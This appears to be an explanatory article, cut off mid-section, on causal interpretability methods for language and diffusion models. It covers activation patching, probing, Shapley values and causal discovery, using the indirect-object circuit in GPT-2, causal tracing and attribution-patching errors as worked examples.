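# Comparing causal interpretability methods for language models and diffusion models

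## How language and diffusion models work, and what the four methods claim about them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. The network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute every number inside it, but there are a great many numbers and they are unlabeled.

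Most of this research is on language models, which produce text, with a smaller body of work on diffusion models, which mostly produce images. Researchers use four families of methods on both. In activation patching, an application of causal mediation analysis, they replace a value inside the network and measure how the output changes. "Attention probing" can mean either looking at where the network's attention goes or training small classifiers on its internal values. Researchers also use Shapley values, from game theory, to split the credit for an output among the network's parts. Methods called causal discovery are used to infer a graph of which parts influence which.

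*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why a model's internals matter even when its outputs look fine. A model might refuse a user's request because something inside it tracks toxicity, or because of a superficial cue, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two refusals look identical from outside, but the model that tracks toxicity is much more likely to behave well on requests that nobody has tested.

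### The transformer language model

A language model outputs a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary being the next one in the text. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce a paragraph, the software samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model gives "Mary" a high probability and "John" a low one. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and the sentence is the running example for language models.

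Language models are usually decoder-only transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. For example, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position.

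A layer has two parts. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

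Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, called the attention weights. If a head at the final word "to" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Mary", it adds 0.8 times the value vector computed at "Mary" to its output. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, then converts that output back into the format of the stream. The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) treats the two pairs separately for this reason.

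The other part of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe one common interpretation, in which each neuron detects some pattern in the stream and, when the pattern occurs, adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

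After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt. An MLP operates within a single position, so anything the model computes at "Mary" can reach the word "to" only through attention heads, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*.

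The final stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every head and MLP. Unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Mary" splits into one term for each of these. (The split is exact only if the final normalisation step's scaling factor is held fixed.) Each term measures only a component's direct effect on the logit. A head in layer 5 may add almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 9 computes its queries from what the earlier head added to the stream.

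### The image diffusion model

During training, an image diffusion model learns to predict the noise that has been added to real images. To generate a picture, it starts with random noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats the process on the result. Each repetition is called a denoising step, and a picture often takes a few dozen. The same layers run at every step, so an experimenter who refers to "layer 12" has to say which steps they mean.

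*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs. DALL-E 2 ran the diffusion process on the image itself, while Stable Diffusion 1 ran it in a compressed latent space and then used a decoder to produce the pixels. In both, a text encoder, which is a separate network such as CLIP, turns the prompt into vectors.

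Stable Diffusion models up to SD-XL predict the noise with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its representation of the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of equal size. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net connect it to the text. They use the attention formula above, except that the queries come from positions in the image and the keys and values come from the tokens of the prompt. At each denoising step, each head therefore produces a map for each token, showing how strongly each position in the image attends to that token.

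Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer, making it a diffusion transformer, and uses several text encoders. It also changed the training target to a "rectified flow", in which the network predicts the direction along a straight line between noise and image. Text and image tokens share one attention operation, so a method built around separate cross-attention layers needs adapting before it applies to this model.

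Most text-to-image systems add guidance. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

prediction = ε(empty) + w · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

where ε is the network's output and a weight w above 1 pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. This is easy to overlook in an experiment. Someone who alters a layer must decide whether to alter it in the pass with the prompt, the pass without it, or both. A shift in the output of the prompted pass alone reaches the combined prediction multiplied by w, whereas the same shift in both passes arrives at its original size. With w at 7, the choice changes the apparent importance of the layer sevenfold.

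The running example for images is the prompt "a house with a red door", which becomes "a house with a blue door".

Diffusion language models apply the same idea to text. They start from masked or scrambled tokens and fill in or revise many positions over several denoising steps. Because they do not generate text strictly from left to right, the last position is not the only one with access to the whole text.

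### A network as a causal model

An epidemiologist studying causes can observe some of the relevant variables, can set very few, and has to guess at the equations. McGrath and colleagues remark that someone analyzing a neural network is in almost the opposite position. The analyst knows the equations and every parameter, can inspect all the variables at once, and can set any combination of them as often as they like.

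They make this precise with the structural causal model, the standard object of causal inference. In such a model, fixed functions compute some variables from others, and the remaining variables are exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model determines them. In a language model, the prompt is exogenous, and the network computes the activations and logits from it. The program that runs the network is therefore already a causal graph. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function that computes Z with the constant z′, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

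Diffusion models fit the same scheme if we treat the random noise as another exogenous variable. In the red door example, both prompts must therefore start from the same noise. Otherwise, a difference between the pictures may come from the noise rather than the word "blue". Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and the experimenter has to keep that noise the same for both prompts too.

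None of this implies that a network reasons about causes or has formed a causal model of the world, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that it does. Even complete knowledge of the graph doesn't explain much by itself, because the graph connects an enormous number of quantities, hardly any of which mean anything to a person. Researchers want a much smaller graph, with a few variables that someone can name, that still accounts for the behaviour.

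### What can serve as a component

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and alter. It is called a mediator when the researcher treats it as a link on the causal path from input to output. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of mediator, on the grounds that each type trades some advantages for others.

A model has few enough layers that even slow experiments can cover all of them. But each layer carries many kinds of information at once, so learning that layer 20 matters doesn't show what it does. Models have more attention heads than layers, but the heads are still easy to list, and they are useful for studying how information moves between words. However, most heads have several functions, and when an experimenter disables one, others may compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

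Neurons are a network's smallest built-in units. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Grouping neurons hardly helps, because *n* neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups and none is guaranteed to match a concept.

The favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons, and keeping only a few concepts active at a time. If so, directions, or subspaces spanned by several directions, are better mediators than individual neurons. But there are infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones requires an added component whose weights are not part of the network.

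The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool of this kind. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations and approximately reconstructs them as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the directions, and the learned directions are called SAE features. People then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

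Researchers have used SAE features to pick out quite specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But SAEs reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly, and nobody has a list of the network's true features to compare with. Different sets of directions can also score about equally well on the training objective. A feature labelled "red" is therefore a candidate mediator, and only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on it. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions.

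### Three levels of claim

A finding about a component can be weak or strong, and which it is is often unclear from the wording. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such findings by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder": association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next level up.

Their worked example is refusal. At the level of association, a researcher records a layer's activations on many prompts and finds that they predict whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that intervening on the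 layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes may produce the same effect, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

A counterfactual claim is about one particular run. For example, it might say that a model that complied with a harmful request would have refused if its activations had been changed in a specific way. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it has for the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such a question is to infer from the observed run all the background conditions that produced it, make the change, and then compute the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue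 that ordinary patching makes the change but lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps.

This objection seems too strict for a deterministic network. If the prompt is the only exogenous variable, as McGrath and colleagues treat it, there are no hidden background conditions to infer, so rerunning the network with the Colosseum activations in layer 5 produces the counterfactual output. The objection does apply to claims about concepts. "The answer would have been Rome if the model had represented the tower as Italian" involves a variable, location, that the program does not define. Supporting this claim requires showing that the layer-5 activations carry location and nothing else that matters. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

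They also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and classified words such as "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. In 53.5% of the claims that received a valid score, the wording was at a higher level than the method.

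This figure is uncertain because language models did the classifying, and seven of them agreed only moderately on the level of the wording (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). If purely conventional phrases are excused, the share falls to 47.0%. That is still high enough that a reader should take "the model encodes X" to mean "a classifier can predict X from the activations" unless the paper provides stronger evidence.

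### Five things to fix

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating and which interventions stand behind it. For a claim about part of a network, that comes down to five choices: the component, the contrast input, the intervention, the outcome measure and the range of prompts. The contrast input is a second input that differs from the first only in the respect under study and supplies the replacement activations. A complete specification for each running example might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

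| | The apple sentence | The red door |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One attention head, at the final word "to" | One cross-attention layer, in the first ten denoising steps, in the pass with the prompt |
| Contrast input | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | "a house with a blue door", from the same starting noise |
| Intervention | Overwrite the head's output with its output on the contrast input | Overwrite the layer's output with its output on the contrast input, step for step |
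| Outcome measure | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Share of pictures in which a classifier labels the door red |
| Range of prompts | 200 sentences of this pattern with other names and objects | 50 objects and colour pairs, each with 20 different noises |

Changing any row changes what the experiment tests. The correct next word in the contrast sentence is also a name, but it is "John", so this experiment picks out components that help determine *which* name comes next. Overwriting the head with zeros would also pick out components that help determine whether the next word is a name.

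The outcome row is harder to fill in for images. A language model outputs a logit for "Mary" directly, but a diffusion model doesn't output a number for the redness of a door, so the experimenter must measure it with a separate tool that introduces its own errors.

For methods that only observe, the intervention row reads "none", which is enough to place their results at the level of association.

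### The question behind each method

Activation patching measures how much the output would change if a component took the value it has on the contrast input. The result is a claim about the effect of that intervention for the prompts and outcome measure in the table.

"Attention probing" refers to two different practices. Reading attention weights shows which positions a head draws on, and in what proportion. Training a probe, a small classifier or regressor, tests whether a property can be read off from a set of activations, such as which name occurs twice, or what colour the door will be while the picture is still mostly noise. A probe need not involve attention, since it can also be trained on the activations of an MLP. Neither practice changes anything in the network, and Joshi and colleagues put both at the level of association.

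Shapley values divide credit among components that produce an effect together. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Removing only one changes nothing, so a test that removes one component at a time gives both a score of zero. A component's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added, so each head here would get half the credit. Joshi and colleagues class SHAP, the popular tool that applies Shapley values to the features of an input, as an associational method. But they count evidence as interventional if the experimenter modifies the computation, and switching heads on and off to compute Shapley values meets that criterion.

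Causal discovery uses data on a set of variables to infer which of them influence which. A network's wiring is already known, but it shows only which individual activations can influence which others. It doesn't show which of a few dozen heads actually depend on one another when the model completes the apple sentence, or whether a variable such as "repeated name" lies between the prompt and the answer. The arrows in the resulting graph have experimental support if the data come from interventions. With passive recordings, they rest on assumptions, typically including the assumption that no unrecorded variable drives two of the recorded ones. That condition is hard to meet in a network unless one records much more than a few dozen heads.

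## Measuring the effect of a component in a language model

Activation patching is an experiment on two prompts, the original *a* and the contrast input *a′*. Here *a* is the apple sentence, *a′* is the version in which Mary gives the apple, and the outcome Y is again the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". To measure one attention head, M, an experimenter would:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store ("cache") the head's output in each run, M(a) and M(a′).
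2. Run the model on *a* again, overwrite the head's output with M(a′), and let all the later layers recompute from there.
3. Subtract the new Y from the Y of the untouched run on *a*.
4. Repeat with a few hundred prompt pairs and take the average.

The result is the head's removal effect, which is how much of the behaviour disappears when the head alone takes its value from the contrast input:

removal effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

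The first entry in each bracket is the prompt the model runs on, and the second is the prompt the head's output comes from. Suppose Y is 3 on *a*, −3 on *a′* and 1 in the patched run. The removal effect is then 3 − 1 = 2, a third of the total effect of 3 − (−3) = 6.

The experiment also works in the other direction. The experimenter runs the model on *a′*, gives the head its original output M(a), and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

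restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Papers on language models usually call the first direction "noising" and the second "denoising". *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the removal effect tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the restoration effect tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", each has a removal effect of zero and a large restoration effect; the reverse is true if the model needs both heads at once. Someone who runs only one direction will therefore miss the heads in one of these cases.

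Papers use the names from causal mediation analysis inconsistently, so the only way to be sure which effect a name refers to is to check the formula. Judea Pearl proposed the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001 for the restoration effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, using the same term for the removal effect and "pure indirect effect" for the restoration effect. *Slaying the Hydra* uses the same pair of names, but according to one of its footnotes, VanderWeele's own term for the removal effect was "total indirect effect".

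### Gender bias and factual recall

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied the method to language models in a study of gender bias, mostly in GPT-2. The outcome was the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". In the paper's worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The paper expresses the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

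They then ran the nurse sentence with one neuron, or a set of neurons, held at its value for "man". They call the resulting change a natural indirect effect, in Pearl's sense. But if we take the nurse sentence as the original prompt, the same run measures a removal effect, which is how much of the stereotype goes away when those neurons are changed. So the name also depends on which prompt we treat as the original.

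The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "she" refers to the nurse if the continuation is "was caring" and to the farmer if it is "was screaming". These experiments patched in the heads' attention weights from the same sentence with "he" instead of "she".

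The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and a greedy search picked its first six heads from layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. The other 134 heads may still have effects that partly cancel out, since Vig and colleagues also found that many heads reduce the effect.

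In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used restoration to look for where a model stores facts, a procedure they called causal tracing. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the experimenter first adds random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject to obscure what the sentence is about. In one of the paper's examples, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noised run, one token and one group of layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns.

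Meng and colleagues found that the average effect of MLPs was largest in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They took this as evidence that those layers store the fact, and used it to decide where their editing method, ROME, should change the model's weights. Hase and colleagues later tested that inference, and their results are at the end of this section.

### Choices that change the result

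Adding noise works on any sentence and doesn't require a second one for contrast, but it destroys all the model's information about the subject. A restored activation may bring "Seattle" back because it carries the location, or only because it carries the information that the subject is an American landmark. A contrast sentence about the Colosseum narrows down the explanation because its subject is still a famous structure. Noise can also put the network into states that no text would produce, in which its later layers may behave oddly. Overwriting a component with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, carries the same risk.

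A real contrast input takes more work, because the two prompts have to line up token by token. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, for example, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a program's comments or function names contradict its code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs: one consistent, one with a misleading cue (such as "odd" in place of "even") and one with altered code. Each variant differs from the consistent one by one or two small edits, and all four models they tested split the edited text into the same number of tokens. They could therefore copy the residual stream at any position from one version to the other, and they did so in both directions.

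Patching results can also vary substantially with the choice of outcome metric, as Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in earlier work cited by Abdelsalam and colleagues. This is partly because the same change in logit difference can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only plausible next words, and patching a head lowers the logit difference by 2. If the difference was 6, the probability of "Mary" falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it was 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. The logit difference is usually the better measure for a question about which name comes next, but unlike probability, it cannot detect a component that raises or lowers both names together.

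The ratio Vig and colleagues used is the exponential of a logit difference, so a few sentences with extreme ratios can dominate an average. They repeated their analyses with other measures, including the difference between probabilities, and reported similar findings.

Researchers also have to choose how many components to patch at once. Causal tracing usually restores a window of adjacent layers. Hase and colleagues use five layers by default and ten in their Space Needle example. A window helps when each layer adds only a little of the information, but it lowers the resolution. With a window of ten, a peak at layer 15 could come from anywhere between about layer 10 and layer 20.

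One also cannot predict the effect of a group of components by adding up the effects of its members. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is patched.

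### Why removal and restoration disagree

Subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect leaves

Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′, M(a′))

which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call the interaction. It measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In a transformer there is always such a dependence to worry about, because the residual stream carries information around any component one might patch, and later layers combine the two non-linearly.

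The interaction equals δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where δ_M is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is an average of the second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to shrink as the two prompts become more alike.

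Their measurements fit this. When the contrast sentence only swapped the two names, ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by removal effect and by restoration effect gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.919. The correlation was 0.509 when the contrast sentence had three different names and none repeated. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

A contrast input that is very close to the original can hide components that matter. When the contrast swaps the names, all four of the circuit's induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the removal ranking, including one (layer 5, head 5) that ranks second when the contrast repeats no name. These heads help the model detect a repeated name, and a sentence with its names swapped still contains one. The choice of contrast determines which effects an experiment can detect, so two studies may disagree about a head only because they used different contrasts.

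### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one forward pass for each component and prompt pair. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and neurons and SAE features are far more numerous than heads. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates every component's effect with a single backward pass.

Let z be a component's output on the prompt that the model is running, and let z + δ be its output on the other prompt. With the rest of the input held fixed, the outcome is a function of z alone, and Taylor's theorem gives the effect of the patch:

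Y(z + δ) − Y(z) = ∇Y(z) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where ∇Y is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. (The removal effect is minus this quantity, since it counts what is lost.) The backward pass is the same routine that computes gradients during training, and it produces the gradient for all components together. The whole map therefore costs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are.

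The approximation is exact if the outcome responds linearly to the component, but it often doesn't. Some earlier fixes corrected for curvature close to the component, such as that of a neuron's own activation function. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the curvature of the whole network after the patch was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

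They correct for this by also computing the second term. H is far too large to construct, but computing δᵀHδ requires only the product Hδ, which can be found by differentiating ∇Y · δ in a further backward pass. For large patches, they divide δ into K equal steps and repeat the calculation at each, which makes the bound on the remaining error proportional to 1/K². The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

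| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for indirect objects in most models, but in Pythia-410M the patch is so large that a single quadratic step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, the errors after five steps are still between 32% and 64%, depending on the model, which is too large to support claims about individual components.

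The second-order correction also takes more computation than it first appears to. A single backward pass gives the first-order estimate for all components, but the second-order term needs a separate calculation for each. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the one-step version, whereas an exact patch of that head takes one forward pass. They also propose a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the first-order estimate, to flag the heads that need correcting. But the score contains the same term that the correction adds, so anyone who has computed it can already make the one-step correction. The score seems most useful for deciding where to use exact patches or the multi-step version.

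In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They patch a small set of components to measure their effects exactly, then add a learned correction to the estimates for the others.

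In practice, people screen components with attribution patching and then apply exact patching to a short list. The screening step can miss important components. Zhang and Wang give the example of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which helps detect the repeated name. Exact patching ranks it as the seventh most important head, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th.

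### Self-repair in the indirect-object circuit

Exact patching can also miss some effects, and the standard example is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small in 2023. Several groups of early heads detect that "John" occurs twice and where it occurs. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two "negative name movers" push the output towards the wrong answer.

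*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three name mover heads changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. The effect is much smaller than expected because eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Self-repair makes removal effects misleading for both name movers and their backups. Removing a name mover has little effect because another component takes over its role, while removing a backup that is dormant in the intact model has little effect because the backup isn't doing anything yet. Gong and colleagues prove that no scoring method that uses only the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

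One way to find backup heads is to measure every head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This separates the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score computed on the intact model alone reached 0.665. When other sets of three heads that did a similar amount of damage were removed instead, recovery of the backups fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general. The main limitation is that the analyst must first identify the primary heads, which here are the name movers.

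The backup heads also don't all behave like backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested them one at a time, using patches from a contrast sentence instead of the zeros that Gong and colleagues used. The effect of removing one backup (layer 10, head 2) rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are removed, as expected. Another (layer 11, head 2) goes from hurting performance on the task to helping it. But three heads that Wang and colleagues had described as resembling name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they look more like additional name movers than backups.

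### Holding later components fixed

Researchers can also prevent the repair. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. In a standard puzzle, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so by a simple "what if" test her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw did make a difference, because without it the bottle would not have shattered.

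In a network, this means pinning some components that come after M to the values they have in the ordinary run. The literature calls the pinned components witnesses, W. The removal effect becomes:

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

If the backup name movers are among the witnesses, their outputs stay at their usual values when the name movers are changed, so the measured effect includes the damage from that change.

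An experimenter rarely knows in advance which components are the backups, so the witness-integrated effect averages over many random draws. Each draw determines which components the experimenter patches, which they pin and which recompute freely. The effect is E[S(M; W)], where S is the removal effect above (or the equivalent restoration effect) and the expectation is over the sets M and W.

Integrating witnesses reverses the ranking of the backup heads and the name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Scored alone, the backup heads have a removal effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With witnesses integrated, the backup heads score 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

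The two pairs of numbers measure different things. The 0.14 correctly predicts what happens if someone patches the name movers and leaves the rest of the model free to respond. The 1.16 describes how much the model relies on the name movers in normal operation, with some of the repair blocked. The first number matters for disabling a behaviour. The second is more useful for explaining how the intact model produces "Mary", though it describes the network in a state that it never enters on its own, and its size depends on how the experimenter draws the witnesses.

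Holding all of the later heads fixed removes most of the early heads' influence from the measurement. This is because early heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, affect the output mostly through later heads.

The 0.74 is also hard to reconcile with the head-by-head results in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The top name mover in that paper (layer 9, head 9) has a restoration effect of 2.575 and a removal effect of only 0.294, which shows the same masking. But it ranks 12th by removal effect, ahead of the four backups that most resemble name movers, which rank between 15th and 128th. The two papers use different contrast sentences, and one compares groups of heads while the other compares single heads. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. The masking of the name movers seems well supported, but the relative ranking of the backups depends on the set-up.

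### The JuntaLearner algorithm

Averaging over random sets takes a great many forward passes, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues wrote an algorithm, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing. Every head starts with an equal chance of selection, governed by a trainable number. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds random noise to these numbers and selects the k heads with the highest totals.
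2. It draws witnesses from the heads that come later, if the user has asked for any.
3. It patches the selected heads, pins the witnesses, and computes the removal effect on a batch of prompt pairs.
4. It uses an approximate gradient to adjust the numbers, so that sets with large effects become more likely.

The set size k starts large and shrinks, with defaults of 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2 small. Large sets can include both a name mover and its backups, so that neither can compensate for the other. The smaller sets then help to separate their contributions. Finally, the algorithm rescales the gradients it recorded, caps the extreme ones, and ranks the heads by the results.

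Training JuntaLearner on Llama-3.1-8B took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head exactly. On smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching. Averaged over fifteen model-task combinations, its circuits were almost the same quality as those built from exact single-head removal effects, and better than those built from gradient approximations.

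So the practical benefit is mostly speed on large models, and the witnesses contribute little to it. Pinning all eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama and gave mixed results on a third model, Qwen3-1.7B. The default settings for all three models pin no heads. Patching heads in sets appears to expose most of the masking without any pinning, perhaps because little remains to compensate for the patch when a set contains both the name movers and their backups.

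### What localisation says about editing

ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP matrix, in a layer chosen from causal tracing results averaged across facts. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) reproduced correctly before editing. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers, and recorded how much the edit raised that answer's probability.

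The tracing effect had almost no relationship with edit success. The correlation was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This first result is weaker than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Further experiments provide stronger evidence. They combined four editing methods with five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and reinforcing one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so much of it was still unexplained, but tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for an edit designed to mimic causal tracing, in which the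 model has to produce the true answer from a noised subject, but even there tracing effects added only about 3 points. The main result also held with a second dataset, with GPT2-XL and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

These results count against using causal tracing to choose a layer to edit. They also undermine the common practice of validating a localisation claim by editing the suggested component and pointing to the change in behaviour. If an edit works nearly everywhere, its success at one component is weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there.

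Causal tracing measures which activations, once restored, bring back an answer in one run of the model. An edit changes weights, and it can succeed by overriding what the other layers contribute, so Hase and colleagues' results do not show that the tracing measurements were wrong. They suggest something similar, that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to. They also note that tracing helped to establish the importance of the last subject token, which is where ROME works best on average. Their experiments cover short English statements of fact and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. For the facts they tested, the way to find a good layer to edit was to edit several and compare the results.

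## Measuring the effect of a component in an image diffusion model

Patching a diffusion model follows much the same recipe as patching a language model, except that the network runs a few dozen times instead of once and the result is a picture instead of a set of logits. To test one layer on the red door, an experimenter would:

1. Draw one starting noise and generate a picture from it with the prompt "a house with a blue door", storing the layer's output at every denoising step.
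2. Generate a picture from the same noise with "a house with a red door", overwriting the layer's output at each step with the stored output for that step.
3. Use a separate tool to judge the colour of the door in the finished picture.
4. Repeat with other prompt pairs and other starting noises, and count how often the colour changes.

The result is a removal effect. Copying the red-door outputs into the blue-door run gives a restoration effect.

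### What a patch carries with it

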